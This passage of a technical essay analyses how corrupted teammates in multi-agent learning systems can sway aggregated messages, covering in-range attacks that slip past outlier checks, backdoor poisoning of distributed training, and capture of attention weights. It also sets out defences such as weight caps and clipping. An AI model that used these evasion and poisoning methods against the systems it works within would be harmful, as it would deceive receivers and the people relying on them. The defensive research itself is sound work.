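An attacker can also push the median in a direction in which honest messages never differ. Suppose the two entries of an honest message always match, and the honest messages are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). If a corrupted sender sends (100, −100), the median is 2 for the first entry and 1 for the second, which gives (2, 1). Both values are within the honest range, but the policy has never received a vector whose entries differ.

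The convex hull of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted averages, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. In the example, it is the line segment from (0, 0) to (3, 3), and (2, 1) lies outside it. A plain average of honest messages is always in their convex hull.

Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, give an example of how agreeing on each coordinate separately can fail. Three honest processes hold the probability vectors (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). With a faulty fourth process, they may settle on 1/6 in every coordinate. Each entry is within the range of the honest values, but the three probabilities add up to 1/2 instead of 1.

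To guarantee a vector inside the honest convex hull, a receiver needs

$$n \ge (d+1)f + 1$$

messages. With one corrupted sender and messages of 64 numbers, that means 66 senders. Five messages are enough only if each contains at most three numbers.

If one message may be corrupted and the receiver doesn't know which, the output has to lie in the convex hull of the remaining messages whichever one is removed. If three messages of two numbers each form the corners of a triangle, no such output exists, because removing a corner leaves only the opposite side and no point lies on all three sides. With a fourth message, there is always a suitable point. Either one of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the rest, or the four form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross, and the inner point or the crossing stays in the convex hull whichever message is removed. For up to $f$ corrupted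 messages of $d$ numbers each, Vaidya and Garg rely on Tverberg's theorem, which states that $(d+1)f+1$ points can always be divided into $f+1$ groups whose convex hulls share a point. Removing any $f$ messages leaves at least one group intact, so the shared point remains in the convex hull of the others.

Vaidya and Garg also require $n \ge 3f+1$ so that all honest processes can agree on one answer, but receivers of run-time messages don't have to agree. If delays force a receiver to act without $f$ of the messages, the remaining $n-f$ must still number at least $(d+1)f+1$, so $n$ must be at least $(d+2)f+1$, or 67 in the example. *Byzantine Approximate Agreement on Graphs* (2019) credits Mendes and colleagues with this limit for networks without a bound on delays, and Ghinea, Liu-Zhang and Wattenhofer (2023) give both limits.

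When there are enough messages, a linear program can find a safe point, which is a vector that can be written as a weighted average of the messages in each possible group of $n-f$. For five messages of three numbers, the program has only 23 variables. In the example with matching entries, it would return a point between (1, 1) and (2, 2), so the entries would match again.

A point inside the convex hull may still be far from the honest average. *Improved Solutions for Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Centroid Computation* (2023) proves that a rule that always picks a point inside the hull can't guarantee an error below $2d$ times the best achievable for a message of $d$ numbers, or 128 times for a message of 64.

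Leaving the convex hull is also sometimes harmless. The convex hull of four messages has at most three dimensions, so in a 64-dimensional space even a tiny random error will almost certainly move the result outside it. Requiring the result to stay inside the hull is most useful for messages whose entries must fit together, such as probabilities or the coordinates of a position on a road. For other embeddings, the size and direction of the error probably matter more.

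### Shorter messages and medians over actions

Shortening the messages reduces the error. Cutting them from 64 independent numbers to 4 reduces the attacker's shift of the median from 2.4 to 0.6. With three numbers, a team of five senders can also satisfy the convex-hull condition. A small vocabulary of discrete symbols would limit senders further. The result from Das and colleagues suggests that some tasks need very little bandwidth, but it concerns one junction, and a team that has to share maps may lose more by shortening its messages.

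The receiver can also keep the long messages and take the median later, after the policy has turned them into something shorter. In the braking example, the receiver could compute a score from each message and take the median of the five scores. The attacker then corrupts only one score, instead of causing 64 small shifts that the weights add up. Each honest score is standard normal, so the attacker can shift the median by 0.30 instead of 2.4, however long the messages are.

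AME, the method that runs a policy on many subsets of the messages, applies this idea to real policies. For continuous actions such as acceleration, *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* replaces the majority vote with the median of the proposed actions in each coordinate. If the receiver uses every subset of $k$ messages, more than half of the subsets must be free of corrupted ones:

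$$\binom{n-f}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k}.$$

Each entry of the chosen action then lies between values that the policy proposed from honest messages alone. With subsets of one message, the condition requires only that most messages be honest. With five messages and one corrupted, pairs also work because 6 of the 10 contain only honest messages, but groups of three fail because only 4 of the 10 do.

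The relevant dimension is now that of the action, which may be one number for speed or two for acceleration in a plane. However, the method relies on honest messages overlapping enough to suggest similar actions. In the paper's example of a car, some messages suggest 40 miles per hour and others 50, so 45 is also safe. But if half the subsets of messages lead to swerving left around an obstacle and the other half to swerving right, the median action is to drive straight into it.

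## Corrupted messages that stay within the honest spread

The median and the trimmed mean limit the harm from the huge values that attackers sent in most of the calculations so far. But under either rule, an attacker can cause almost as large an error by sending values that an honest teammate might have sent, and a message made of such values can pass checks that look for outliers.

### Ordinary values in the five-message example

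Suppose again that four honest messages are standard normal in each coordinate and an attacker chooses the fifth. The table gives illustrative calculations of each aggregate's expected shift in one coordinate.

| Corrupted value | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean, $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

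An attacker who sends 1 instead of 10 gives up 90% of the effect on the average, but only about 12% of the effect on the median. The median cannot exceed the third smallest honest value, which is below 1 in 88% of cases. The median therefore leaves an attacker little to gain from extreme values, but a modest value still causes nearly the worst-case error.

The plain average shifts least when the corrupted value is below about 1.5 standard deviations. At a corrupted value of 1, its root-mean-square distance from the honest average is 0.22, which is less than the expected shift alone for either robust rule.

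This comparison depends on how much the honest messages differ at that step. If the four honest teammates agree closely, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a corrupted value of 1 still moves the average by 0.2 but moves the median by only 0.03. The value may be normal over a whole episode and still be an outlier at that step. The average does better only when honest messages differ from one another about as much as they differ from the corrupted one.

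### What counts as in range

"In range" can mean several things for a message with many entries. The simplest definition treats each coordinate separately. If honest entries in coordinate $k$ have mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, a message $x$ is in range if

$$|x_k - \mu_k| \le c\,\sigma_k \quad \text{for every } k .$$

A second definition limits the norm, $\|x - \mu\| \le R$. The strictest definition requires the joint distribution of the messages under attack to be statistically close to that of an honest team's messages.

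A receiver that checks each entry of a 64-number message can't set $c = 1$, because almost every honest message has some entry beyond one standard deviation. Even with $c = 3$, about 16% of honest messages fail the check. Honest messages have a typical norm of 8, so a check on the norm would allow norms around 8.

The next table shows the results of both checks for four corrupted messages, using the braking policy from the discussion of dimension. That policy sums the 64 entries of the aggregate, each weighted by +1/8 or −1/8. "Signs matched" means that each entry has the same sign as its weight.

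| Corrupted message | Every entry within 3 | Length near 8 | Shift of the score, average | Shift of the score, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size 3 in every entry, signs matched | yes | no | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 8 in one entry, 0 elsewhere | no | yes | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Size 1 in every entry, signs matched | yes | yes | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| The sender's own honest message, signs matched | usually | yes | 1.3 | 1.5 |

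The second message looks harmless only because this policy spreads its weight over all 64 entries. If the policy relied on just the entry with the 8, averaging the messages would shift the score by 1.6.

Both checks together stop the first two messages but not the others. The third lies about 11.3 from each honest message, the typical distance between two honest messages, so comparing distances doesn't expose it either. Plain averaging handles this message better than the median, but neither does well. The message moves the score by more than three standard deviations of the honest average with plain averaging, and by more than four with the median.

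The last message is even harder to detect, because the attacker changes only the signs of its entries. When entries are independent and normal, a message's probability density depends only on its length, which sign changes don't affect, so even a test based on that density would pass it. The receiver could catch it by computing each message's braking score separately, since honest scores have a standard deviation of 1 and this message scores about 6.4. But a real policy responds to many directions, and the important ones change with the situation.

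*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) uses the strictest kind of definition, limiting how well any statistical test could detect an attack on what a single agent observes. Its attacks were much harder to detect automatically than earlier ones, and a small study suggested that people also found them harder to spot.

If a corrupted sender's messages had to match the distribution of honest ones exactly, it could no longer push steadily in one direction, but it could still lie about when things happen. Suppose a lookout is the only agent watching an area where a danger appears at random in 5% of steps. A corrupted lookout could report danger in 5% of steps, choosing only steps when there is none. Its reports would have the same distribution as honest ones, so the receiver would learn of the lie only from the resulting accidents.

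An attacker that copies an honest message, as in the bucketing tests by Karimireddy and colleagues, also passes any check on a single message. In *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, the attacker copies an honest outlier that has many other honest updates around it. This was often the most damaging attack in the paper's tests. Two identical embeddings from cars in different places would look suspicious, but the receiver still couldn't tell which car was copying.

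### A Little Is Enough

The best-known test of an in-range attack comes from distributed training. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, have all $f$ corrupted workers send the same slightly shifted parameters. The attack has three steps:

1. Compute $s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - f$, the number of honest workers that the attackers need on their side to form a majority.
2. Find the largest $z$ for which a standard normal value falls below $z$ with probability less than $(n-s)/n$.
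3. Estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each parameter $j$, and send $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$ from every corrupted worker.

With 24 corrupted workers out of 50, $s$ is 2 and $z$ is 1.75. At least two honest workers will probably be farther out than that, so the corrupted value becomes the median. For one corrupted message in five, the same formula gives a $z$ of 0.25. A $z$ of 1 moves the median farther, so an attacker who wants the largest shift would not use 0.25.

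Baruch and colleagues first measured how much harm a small shift does by moving every worker's parameters by half a standard deviation in each round. Accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4% on small colour photographs and from 96.1% to 89.0% on handwritten digits, an easier task.

They then corrupted about a fifth of 51 workers with a shift of one standard deviation and compared aggregators on the photographs. Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues, keeps only the vector closest to its nearest neighbours. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a subset, then takes a trimmed mean of it.

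| Rule | Fall in accuracy, relative to 59.6% |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

Krum did worst because it selected a corrupted vector outright. The corrupted vectors were identical to one another and about as far from the honest ones as the honest ones were from each other, which made them look like the centre of a group. The plain average did best because it diluted the shift. When 24% of workers shifted their vectors by 1.5 standard deviations in the digit model test, the average moved by 0.36 standard deviations.

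The trimmed mean in these tests keeps the $n-2f$ values nearest the median, whereas the usual version drops a fixed number from each end. This favours a tight cluster of corrupted values near the middle, so it may do somewhat worse than the usual version. The attack's effect could also build up over hundreds of rounds, while a single set of run-time messages gives the attack only one chance.

Small shifts can also teach a model a specific error. In another test, 12 of the 51 workers tried to make the model label any image with a bright square in one corner as class 0, while limiting their changes to 0.2 standard deviations. With the trimmed mean, the attack worked on every marked digit and 80.7% of marked photographs, and the model still recognized 95.3% of ordinary digits. With plain averaging, the attack worked on 36.9% of marked digits and 7.3% of marked photographs. When the attackers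 raised their limit to a full standard deviation, it worked on every marked digit under plain averaging too.

Baruch and colleagues don't recommend the plain average, because one worker sending huge values could still control the result. The conference version of *A Little Is Enough* states that the attack needs enough variance between honest workers. Teammates' messages are likely to meet that condition.

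### When the plain average has the better guarantee

The advantage of averaging has a simple explanation. Let $\bar m$ be the average of the honest messages. If one of five messages is corrupted and equals $x$, the plain average $a$ satisfies

$$a - \bar m = \tfrac{1}{5}\,(x - \bar m).$$

Suppose the farthest honest message is at distance $\xi$ from $\bar m$, and the corrupted one is at most $A$ away. The error of the average is then at most $A/5$. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* proves that no rule able to withstand unlimited values can guarantee an error below $\xi/3$ when one input in five is corrupted. The average therefore has the better guarantee if $A$ is less than $5\xi/3$. For a general corrupted share $\delta$ below one third, the condition is

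$$A < \frac{\xi}{1-2\delta}.$$

The paper applies the same comparison to training. With the plain average, the squared gradient that remains after training is of order $\delta^2 A^2$. With a robust rule whose error is at most $\rho$ times the largest honest distance, it is of order $\rho^2\xi^2$. The paper also proves that no algorithm that treats workers alike can achieve a lower order than $\delta^2 \min(A^2, \xi^2)$. The average reaches this limit when the corrupted gradients are no farther out than the honest ones.

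The experiments used ten workers, one of which changed each digit label $b$ to $9-b$. The table shows some of the accuracies, in percent. A smaller $\beta$ means the workers' data differ more. The defence LFighter groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser group.

| Workers' data | Labels flipped by the attacker | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
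| Similar ($\beta = 5$) | all | 94.2 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 94.4 |
| Different ($\beta = 0.1$) | all | 83.3 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 94.5 |
| Very different ($\beta = 0.01$) | all | 85.1 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 81.6 |
| Very different ($\beta = 0.01$) | none | 94.6 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 86.8 |

The choice of rule hardly matters when the data are similar. At $\beta = 0.1$, LFighter beats the average by 11 points, so the claim in the paper's title holds only for some kinds of data. The average wins when the data differ most, but the last row shows that much of the trimmed mean's deficit comes from discarding honest gradients rather than from the attack.

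Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extend the result to networks without a server. When honest data differ greatly, they find that a weighted average can outperform robust rules in three situations:

- The corrupted share of the whole network is smaller than the largest corrupted share in any honest agent's neighbourhood.
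- The honest agents are no longer connected to one another once the corrupted ones are removed.
- The honest agents have few links to one another, and some of them have a high share of corrupted neighbours.

In one of their networks, only one agent in ten was corrupted, but it supplied a third of some agents' inputs, counting each agent's own model as an input. Repeated averaging spreads the corrupted agent's influence over all ten agents, so the error depends on its one-tenth share of the network. A receiver that acts on a single round of messages doesn't get this dilution, so its error depends on the one-third share. When the agents' data were similar, robust rules did better than the weighted average on this network too.

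Both papers rely on false labels having a limited effect. A corrupted teammate's message has no such limit unless the receiver imposes one, and the limit has to be tight. A check that allows every entry to reach 3 lets through a message of length 24, and the average then does worse than the median. If the receiver instead shortens every message longer than 8 to length 8 before averaging, no corrupted message can move the average by more than 1.6, whereas the median can shift by 2.1 even when the corrupted message has length 8. This method is centred clipping with the centre at zero and $\tau = 8$. It also slightly shortens about half of the honest messages.

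### What the attacker needs to know

An attacker can estimate the spread of honest messages without seeing them. Baruch and colleagues estimated the means and standard deviations from the corrupted workers' own data, assuming that all workers' data come from one distribution. A lone corrupted teammate has only one message of its own per step, but it can collect more by running its encoder over many steps. The estimate needn't be precise. If the attacker overestimates the standard deviation by 50% and sends 1.5 instead of 1, the median's expected shift rises only from 0.26 to 0.29.

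The attack's effect depends much more on whether the attacker knows what the receiver's policy responds to. If the attacker picks the signs of 64 entries of size 1 at random, the median moves just as far, but the braking score typically changes by only about 0.26 instead of 2.1. A teammate often knows what the policy responds to, because cooperative agents commonly share one trained network.

An outsider without access to the team's network has a harder task. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked teams of up to seven simulated drones or self-driving vehicles that exchange learned features to detect objects. The altered messages severely degraded detection even though each entry stayed within a fixed distance of its true value. Outside attackers trained a substitute network and designed attacks on it, but these were almost completely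 ineffective against the team at first. Two networks that do the same job can encode the same input in quite different vectors. The attacks transferred much better once the attackers had intercepted real messages and trained the substitute to produce similar ones.

The attack is stronger when the attackers know more. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) uses a version in which they know the current honest updates and the aggregator. They try six multiples of the standard deviation, from −2 to 2, and send the resulting update that moves the aggregate farthest.

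### Larger teams and cross-checks

The median still limits the damage, but how much remaining shift is acceptable depends on the policy. A shift of four standard deviations in a braking score is probably too large.

More honest senders would reduce the shift. With one corrupted message, the largest expected shift of the median falls from 0.30 per coordinate to 0.12 with ten honest messages and 0.06 with twenty. Over 64 coordinates, the braking score then moves by 1.0 or 0.5 instead of 2.4. The improvement is smaller when measured in standard deviations of the honest average, from 4.8 to 3.1 and then 2.2, because that average also varies less in a larger team. Tu and colleagues likewise found that a single attacker became much weaker as the number of honest agents grew, although several attackers could compensate by coordinating.

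The benefit disappears if the number of corrupted senders grows with the team. When a fifth of a very large team is corrupted, attackers who all send exactly 0.32 can shift the median by 0.32 standard deviations. The same messages would move the plain average by 0.06.

Correlations between the entries of a message offer better protection. If the 64 entries of an honest message depend on four underlying numbers, most combinations of entries never occur, and a message with freely chosen signs stands out. The team can learn these patterns from messages recorded during training. An attacker then has to hide in the directions in which honest messages vary. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) identifies a similar quantity in training with added privacy noise, where an attack is easier to hide if more of the honest noise lies along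 its direction.

A receiver can also compare the actions that different messages lead to. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* tests this with two corrupted and six honest agents over twenty episodes. For each sender, the receiver computes the actions it would choose given different sets of messages that include that sender's. The corrupted senders biased these actions more than the honest ones did, so they could be identified without checking the size of their messages.

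Removing one corrupted sender would let AME, the paper's main defence, use larger subsets of messages. With 30 agents, three of them corrupted, each subset can contain at most five messages. Excluding one corrupted agent raises that limit to eight. The paper doesn't guarantee that the receiver will exclude the right agent, and the receiver could mistake an honest scout for a corrupted one, because a unique warning would also lead to unusual actions.

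## Attention weights: how one sender can capture them and how to cap them

A corrupted message with ordinary values does limited harm if it gets a fifth of the weight. But attention lets each sender influence how much its own message counts, so a receiver that uses attention may give the corrupted message nearly all of the weight.

### Two levers

TarMAC's attention scores each message by how well the sender's signature, usually called a key in work on attention, matches the receiver's query. The softmax, an exponential formula, then turns the scores into weights. A corrupted sender chooses both its key, which sets its weight, and the value that the receiver averages.

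Suppose four honest messages have a score of 0 and a corrupted one has a score of 5. The corrupted sender's weight is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 4} = \frac{148.4}{152.4} \approx 0.97 ,$$

and each honest teammate gets less than 1%. Even a score of 1.4 would give the attacker half the weight. With a weight of 0.97, changing the corrupted value by 1 moves the aggregate by 0.97 instead of the 0.2 of a plain average. The key also does harm without a false value. A corrupted sender could send a value of zero with a high-scoring key, and the receiver would lose almost everything the honest teammates reported.

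An attacker can capture most of the attention weight with a key of ordinary length. If the entries of TarMAC's 16-number keys and queries are independent and standard normal, honest senders' scores have a standard deviation of about 1. A key of typical length that points in the same direction as the query scores about 4 and gets about 90% of the weight. But the attacker has to guess that direction, because the receiver computes its query from its own internal state.

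One key can match many queries at once, as Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Give Me Your Attention*. They studied vision transformers, image models that divide a picture into pieces and relate them through attention. When queries cluster away from the keys, a key moved towards the cluster can become the best match for most of them. In one test on an object detector, the attackers controlled a patch covering less than 0.64% of the picture and targeted one key among at least 625. The attack tried only to draw attention to that key and ignored the model's output, but the detector's average precision fell from 54.4 to 2.05. A standard attack on the output, with a patch of the same size, reduced it to 31.8. Teammates often share one trained network, so their queries may also cluster, and one broadcast message could then capture several receivers' attention.

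Standard gradient attacks do less damage than attacks that also raise the attention scores, because they make little use of the key. They adjust the input step by step along the gradient of the model's error. In the vision transformers that Lovisotto and colleagues examined, this gradient was typically about 20 times smaller through the attention weights than through the values. A standard attack cut one model's accuracy from 85.0% to 13.5%, and an attack that also raised the attention scores cut it to 2.6%. A test that uses only standard attacks could therefore make a team's attention look safer than it is.

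Tests with random faults can be even more misleading. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found that attention helps a model ignore naturally corrupted patches but makes it focus more on patches an attacker has designed.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz bound

A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant $K$ such that changing the input by any distance changes the output by at most $K$ times that distance. When one message in a plain average of five changes, the average moves by 1/5 as much, so $K$ is 1/5 for changes to one message. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that no such constant exists for standard dot-product self-attention, where every input supplies a query, a key and a value.

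A simple case shows why. Suppose a receiver with query $x$ gets two messages, $R$ and $-R$, and each number serves as both key and value. The output is

$$\frac{R e^{Rx} - R e^{-Rx}}{e^{Rx} + e^{-Rx}} = R\tanh(Rx),$$

which has slope $R^2$ at $x = 0$. With $R = 10$, moving the query from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to 7.6. With $R = 100$, a move of 0.01 is enough to take the output to 76. In the general proof, the slope grows with the variance of the other inputs, which has no upper limit.

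A corrupted sender can create this sensitivity by itself. If message $i$ has score $s_i$, weight $\alpha_i$ and value $v_i$, and the aggregate is $a$, then

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i\,(v_i - a).$$

The farther the sender's value is from the aggregate, the more a small change in its key moves the result.

The unlimited growth comes from the dot products that produce the scores and from the values that the weights multiply, not from the softmax itself. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that the softmax's output changes by at most half as much as the scores do. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) shows that the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most half the difference between the largest and smallest change in any score. If an attacker can raise its own score by only 0.4, it can gain at most 0.1 in weight. For an increase of 5, the bound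 on the total change is 2.5, which is no restriction because the total can never exceed 2.

Limiting the size of the inputs restores a Lipschitz bound, but according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bound grows with both the size limit and the number of inputs. Kim and colleagues instead replace the dot product with the scaled negative squared distance between query and key. They prove that the resulting attention function is Lipschitz if the same matrix produces queries and keys.

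A corrupted sender can still capture the weights by sending a key equal to the query, which gets the highest possible score, now 0. If the four honest scores are −5, the corrupted weight is again 0.97. A Lipschitz constant limits the effect of small changes to a message, but a corrupted sender can replace its message entirely.

### Reliance on a few senders

Training can concentrate attention even without an attacker. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a simplified attention layer whose scores and values are free parameters trained together. An input whose value is more useful than the weighted average gains weight. Training then changes that input's value faster than the other inputs' values, which makes it even more useful.

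With logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, one attention weight provably converges to 1 and the rest to 0, even though many other weightings would work equally well. With squared error, the weights usually concentrate only partially because the gradient shrinks sooner.

They also trained a small classifier on word sequences in which every word identified the correct class, so any weighting of the words would have given the right answer. Yet an attacker could easily reverse the prediction by changing one word. A receiver trained by reinforcement learning is more complicated than this layer, but the same feedback could lead it to depend on one teammate when several know the same thing.

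Learned communication in teams can be similarly uneven. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted how often each pair of agents communicated under T2MAC, a method by which agents learn when to communicate and with whom. They found that 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication, though they did not measure attention weights.

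They then trained an attacker to send messages that minimized the team's reward. In a StarCraft battle with nine agents, the team's win rate fell from 81.2% to 27.8%. To reduce the team's dependence on busy channels, they trained a second adversary to block channels, rewarding it for hurting the team while blocking as few as possible. Retraining T2MAC against this adversary raised the win rate under attack to 60.4%. The table gives the percentage of tasks the team completed. AME is the defence that runs the policy on many subsets of the messages.

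| Task | No attack | Learned attack | Attack, with AME | Attack, after retraining | No attack, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 9 agents | 81.2 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 60.4 | 83.7 |
| Navigation, 7 agents | 87.4 | 30.1 | 42.4 | 62.7 | 89.5 |
| Traffic junction, 10 agents | 91.7 | 45.8 | 50.8 | 70.4 | 93.8 |
| Predator and prey, 8 agents | 88.6 | 37.9 | 40.5 | 66.3 | 90.7 |

Retraining helped on every task and did not reduce performance when there was no attack. But at the traffic junction, random messages within the valid range harmed the original team slightly more than the learned attack did, bringing it down to 43.6%. A stronger attack than the learned one might therefore do more damage to the retrained team too.

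It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from spreading communication more evenly. In StarCraft, the busiest channel's frequency fell only from 47.3 to 42.5, while the quietest channel's rose from 8.2 to 15.2. The retrained team had also practised acting with messages missing, which may have helped regardless of how it used its channels. Retraining does not limit the influence of any one sender.

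### Capping the weights

An influence cap on attention sets such a limit. No weight may exceed a maximum $c$, and the receiver redistributes any excess among the other senders:

1. Compute the attention weights as usual.
2. Reduce every weight above $c$ to $c$.
3. Multiply the remaining weights by a common factor so that all the weights again sum to one.
4. If this pushes another weight above $c$, return to step 2.

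With $c = 0.3$, the corrupted weight falls from 0.97 to 0.3, and the four honest teammates share the remaining 0.7 equally, at 0.175 each. If one honest teammate scores 3 and the other three score 0, the first redistribution gives the high-scoring teammate 0.61, which exceeds the cap. The second pass reduces this to 0.3 and leaves 0.133 for each of the other three. Without the cap, the corrupted sender would have cut the high-scoring teammate's weight to 0.12.

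The cap $c$ must be at least $1/n$, or the weights can't sum to one. At exactly $1/n$ the result is the plain average, and at 1 it is ordinary attention. If only three messages arrive and $c = 0.3$, their weights sum to at most 0.9, and the receiver could give the remaining 0.1 to its own embedding or to an empty slot. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) analyses such a slot, which allows the total weight on real inputs to fall below one.

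*Sparse and Constrained Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) uses a capped softmax to limit the total attention each source word receives during translation. Its output is the weighting within the limits that is closest to the ordinary softmax, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The four steps above give the same result when every sender has the same limit.

Capping the weights is not enough if the values are unlimited. A sender with a weight of 0.3 and a value of $x$ contributes $0.3x$, which can be as large as the attacker likes. The next table shows this for honest values of 0.3, −1.1, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.1. The corrupted sender has a score of 5, and each honest sender has a score of 0.

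| Weights | Aggregate, corrupted value 49.6 | Aggregate, values clipped to between −2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, no cap | 48.3 | 1.95 |
| Attention, $c = 0.3$ | 14.95 | 0.67 |
| Plain average | 10 | 0.48 |

Capping the weights and clipping the values together limit a sender's influence. Suppose the receiver clips every value to within $R$ of a fixed point $v_0$, and let $u_i = v_i - v_0$. Because the weights $\alpha_i$ sum to one, the aggregate is $v_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$.

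Now replace one sender's honest message with a corrupted one. Suppose its weight rises from $\alpha'$ to $\alpha$ and its value, measured from $v_0$, changes from $u'$ to $u$. A higher score for one sender never raises another's weight, so every other sender $i$ loses some amount $\delta_i \ge 0$, and these losses add up to $\alpha - \alpha'$. The aggregate therefore moves by

$$\left\|\alpha u - \alpha' u' - \sum_i \delta_i u_i\right\| \le \alpha R + \alpha' R + (\alpha - \alpha')R = 2\alpha R \le 2cR .$$

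If the weight falls instead, the same argument applies with the two messages swapped. Replacing $f$ messages one at a time gives the general bound $2fcR$. With $c = 0.3$ and $R = 2$, one corrupted sender can move the aggregate by at most 1.2 from where an honest message from that sender would have put it. The bound is 4 without the cap and 0.8 for a plain average.

### The same constraint in mean estimation

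Statisticians limit weights in the same way when they estimate the mean of many-dimensional data that include outliers. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, consider weights that sum to one and satisfy

$$w_i \le \frac{1}{n-k},$$

where $k$ is slightly larger than the number of outliers. This set of weights is sometimes called the capped simplex. For example, with five messages and $k = 1$, no weight can exceed 1/4. Every permitted weighting is a mixture of plain averages that each leave out $k$ points.

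Within this set, their methods look for weights that make the largest variance in any direction small. Without the cap, a method could put all the weight on one point, even an outlier, and the variance would be zero. A distant outlier can still pull the weighted mean away from the true one when its weight is capped, but keeping the variance small limits this pull, much as clipping does in the bound for attention. The guarantee also requires the clean data to be stable, meaning that removing a small share of them hardly changes their mean or covariance.

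The theory does not cover a receiver with only a handful of teammates. Oliveira and colleagues require $k/n < 1/3$, and their formula for $k$ adds a safety margin for chance variation. With one corrupted message and a 5% probability of failure, $k$ is at least 7, so the receiver would need at least 22 messages.

### Medians with attention weights

A median doesn't need clipped values, so a receiver might try to combine it with attention by taking a weighted median. For each coordinate, the receiver sorts the values, adds up their weights starting from the smallest value, and takes the value at which the sum reaches one half of the total weight. If corrupted senders hold less than half the total weight, the result lies between the smallest and largest honest values. The proof is the same as for the ordinary median, with weights in place of counts. If corrupted senders hold more than half,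 they can choose the result by all sending the same value.

A single corrupted sender with a weight of 0.97 therefore controls the weighted median, whereas the ordinary median of five messages withstands two corrupted senders. The first premise of the transfer argument requires corrupted senders to be a minority of those the receiver hears from, but with attention they must instead hold less than half of the weight.

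A cap ensures this if

$$f \times c < \tfrac{1}{2} .$$

With $c = 0.3$, one corrupted sender cannot control the weighted median, which for the values in the table is 0.4, the same as the ordinary median. Two corrupted senders could hold 0.6 of the total weight and take control. To withstand two out of five, $c$ must be below 0.25, which leaves little room above the equal weight of 0.2.

*Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) proves a similar result for a weighted soft medoid, whose output stays bounded as long as the corrupted inputs have less total weight than the clean ones.

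### Robust attention as reweighting

Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, start from the observation that an attention output solves a weighted least-squares problem. It is the vector $z$ that minimizes

$$\sum_j \alpha_j \|v_j - z\|^2 .$$

As in other robust M-estimators, they replace the square with a penalty that grows more slowly. The new problem generally has no closed solution, and they approximate it by repeating

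$$z \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j \alpha_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j \alpha_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \max\left(\frac{1}{\|v_j - z\|} - \frac{1}{\gamma},\, 0\right).$$

These weights $w_j$ come from the minimax concave penalty, which usually gave the best results. A value farther than $\gamma$ from the current estimate gets no weight. Three passes are usually enough, and the method can replace the attention layers of a trained model without retraining.

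Hou and colleagues tested it on text, images and graphs. The table shows some of the accuracies, in percent.

| Model and task | No attack, before and after | Under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, sorting news by topic; attacker substitutes words | 94.2 → 93.2 | 19.7 → 39.2 |
| Vision transformer, small photographs; attacker changes each pixel by up to 4/255 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 1.8 → 48.1 |
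| Graph attention network, classifying papers; 40% attack budget | 83.5 → 84.6 | 56.7 → 66.5 |

These are large improvements with little loss of normal accuracy, although three passes raised BERT's running time from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds. None of the tests involved teammates' messages.

The method may also fail to stop a sender that attacks through its key, because it checks the values but keeps the original attention weights $\alpha_j$. Suppose four honest values are 0, a corrupted value is 10, and $\gamma$ has its default value of 4. With equal weights, the iteration starts from the average, 2. The corrupted value is 8 away, so the first pass discards it and returns 0. But if the corrupted sender has captured 97% of the weight, the iteration starts from 9.7. The four honest values are then 9.7 away, so the first pass discards them and returns 10.

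Capping the weights at 0.3 first would fix this example. The starting point would be 3, the corrupted value would be 7 away, and the first pass would again return 0.

### The teammate who knows

A cap also limits an honest sender that deserves most of the weight. Suppose one teammate has seen something important and the receiver's query matches its key with a score of 5, while the other four score 0. Ordinary attention gives that teammate's value 97% of the weight. With a cap of $c = 0.3$, it gets only 30%, and each of the others gets 17.5%.

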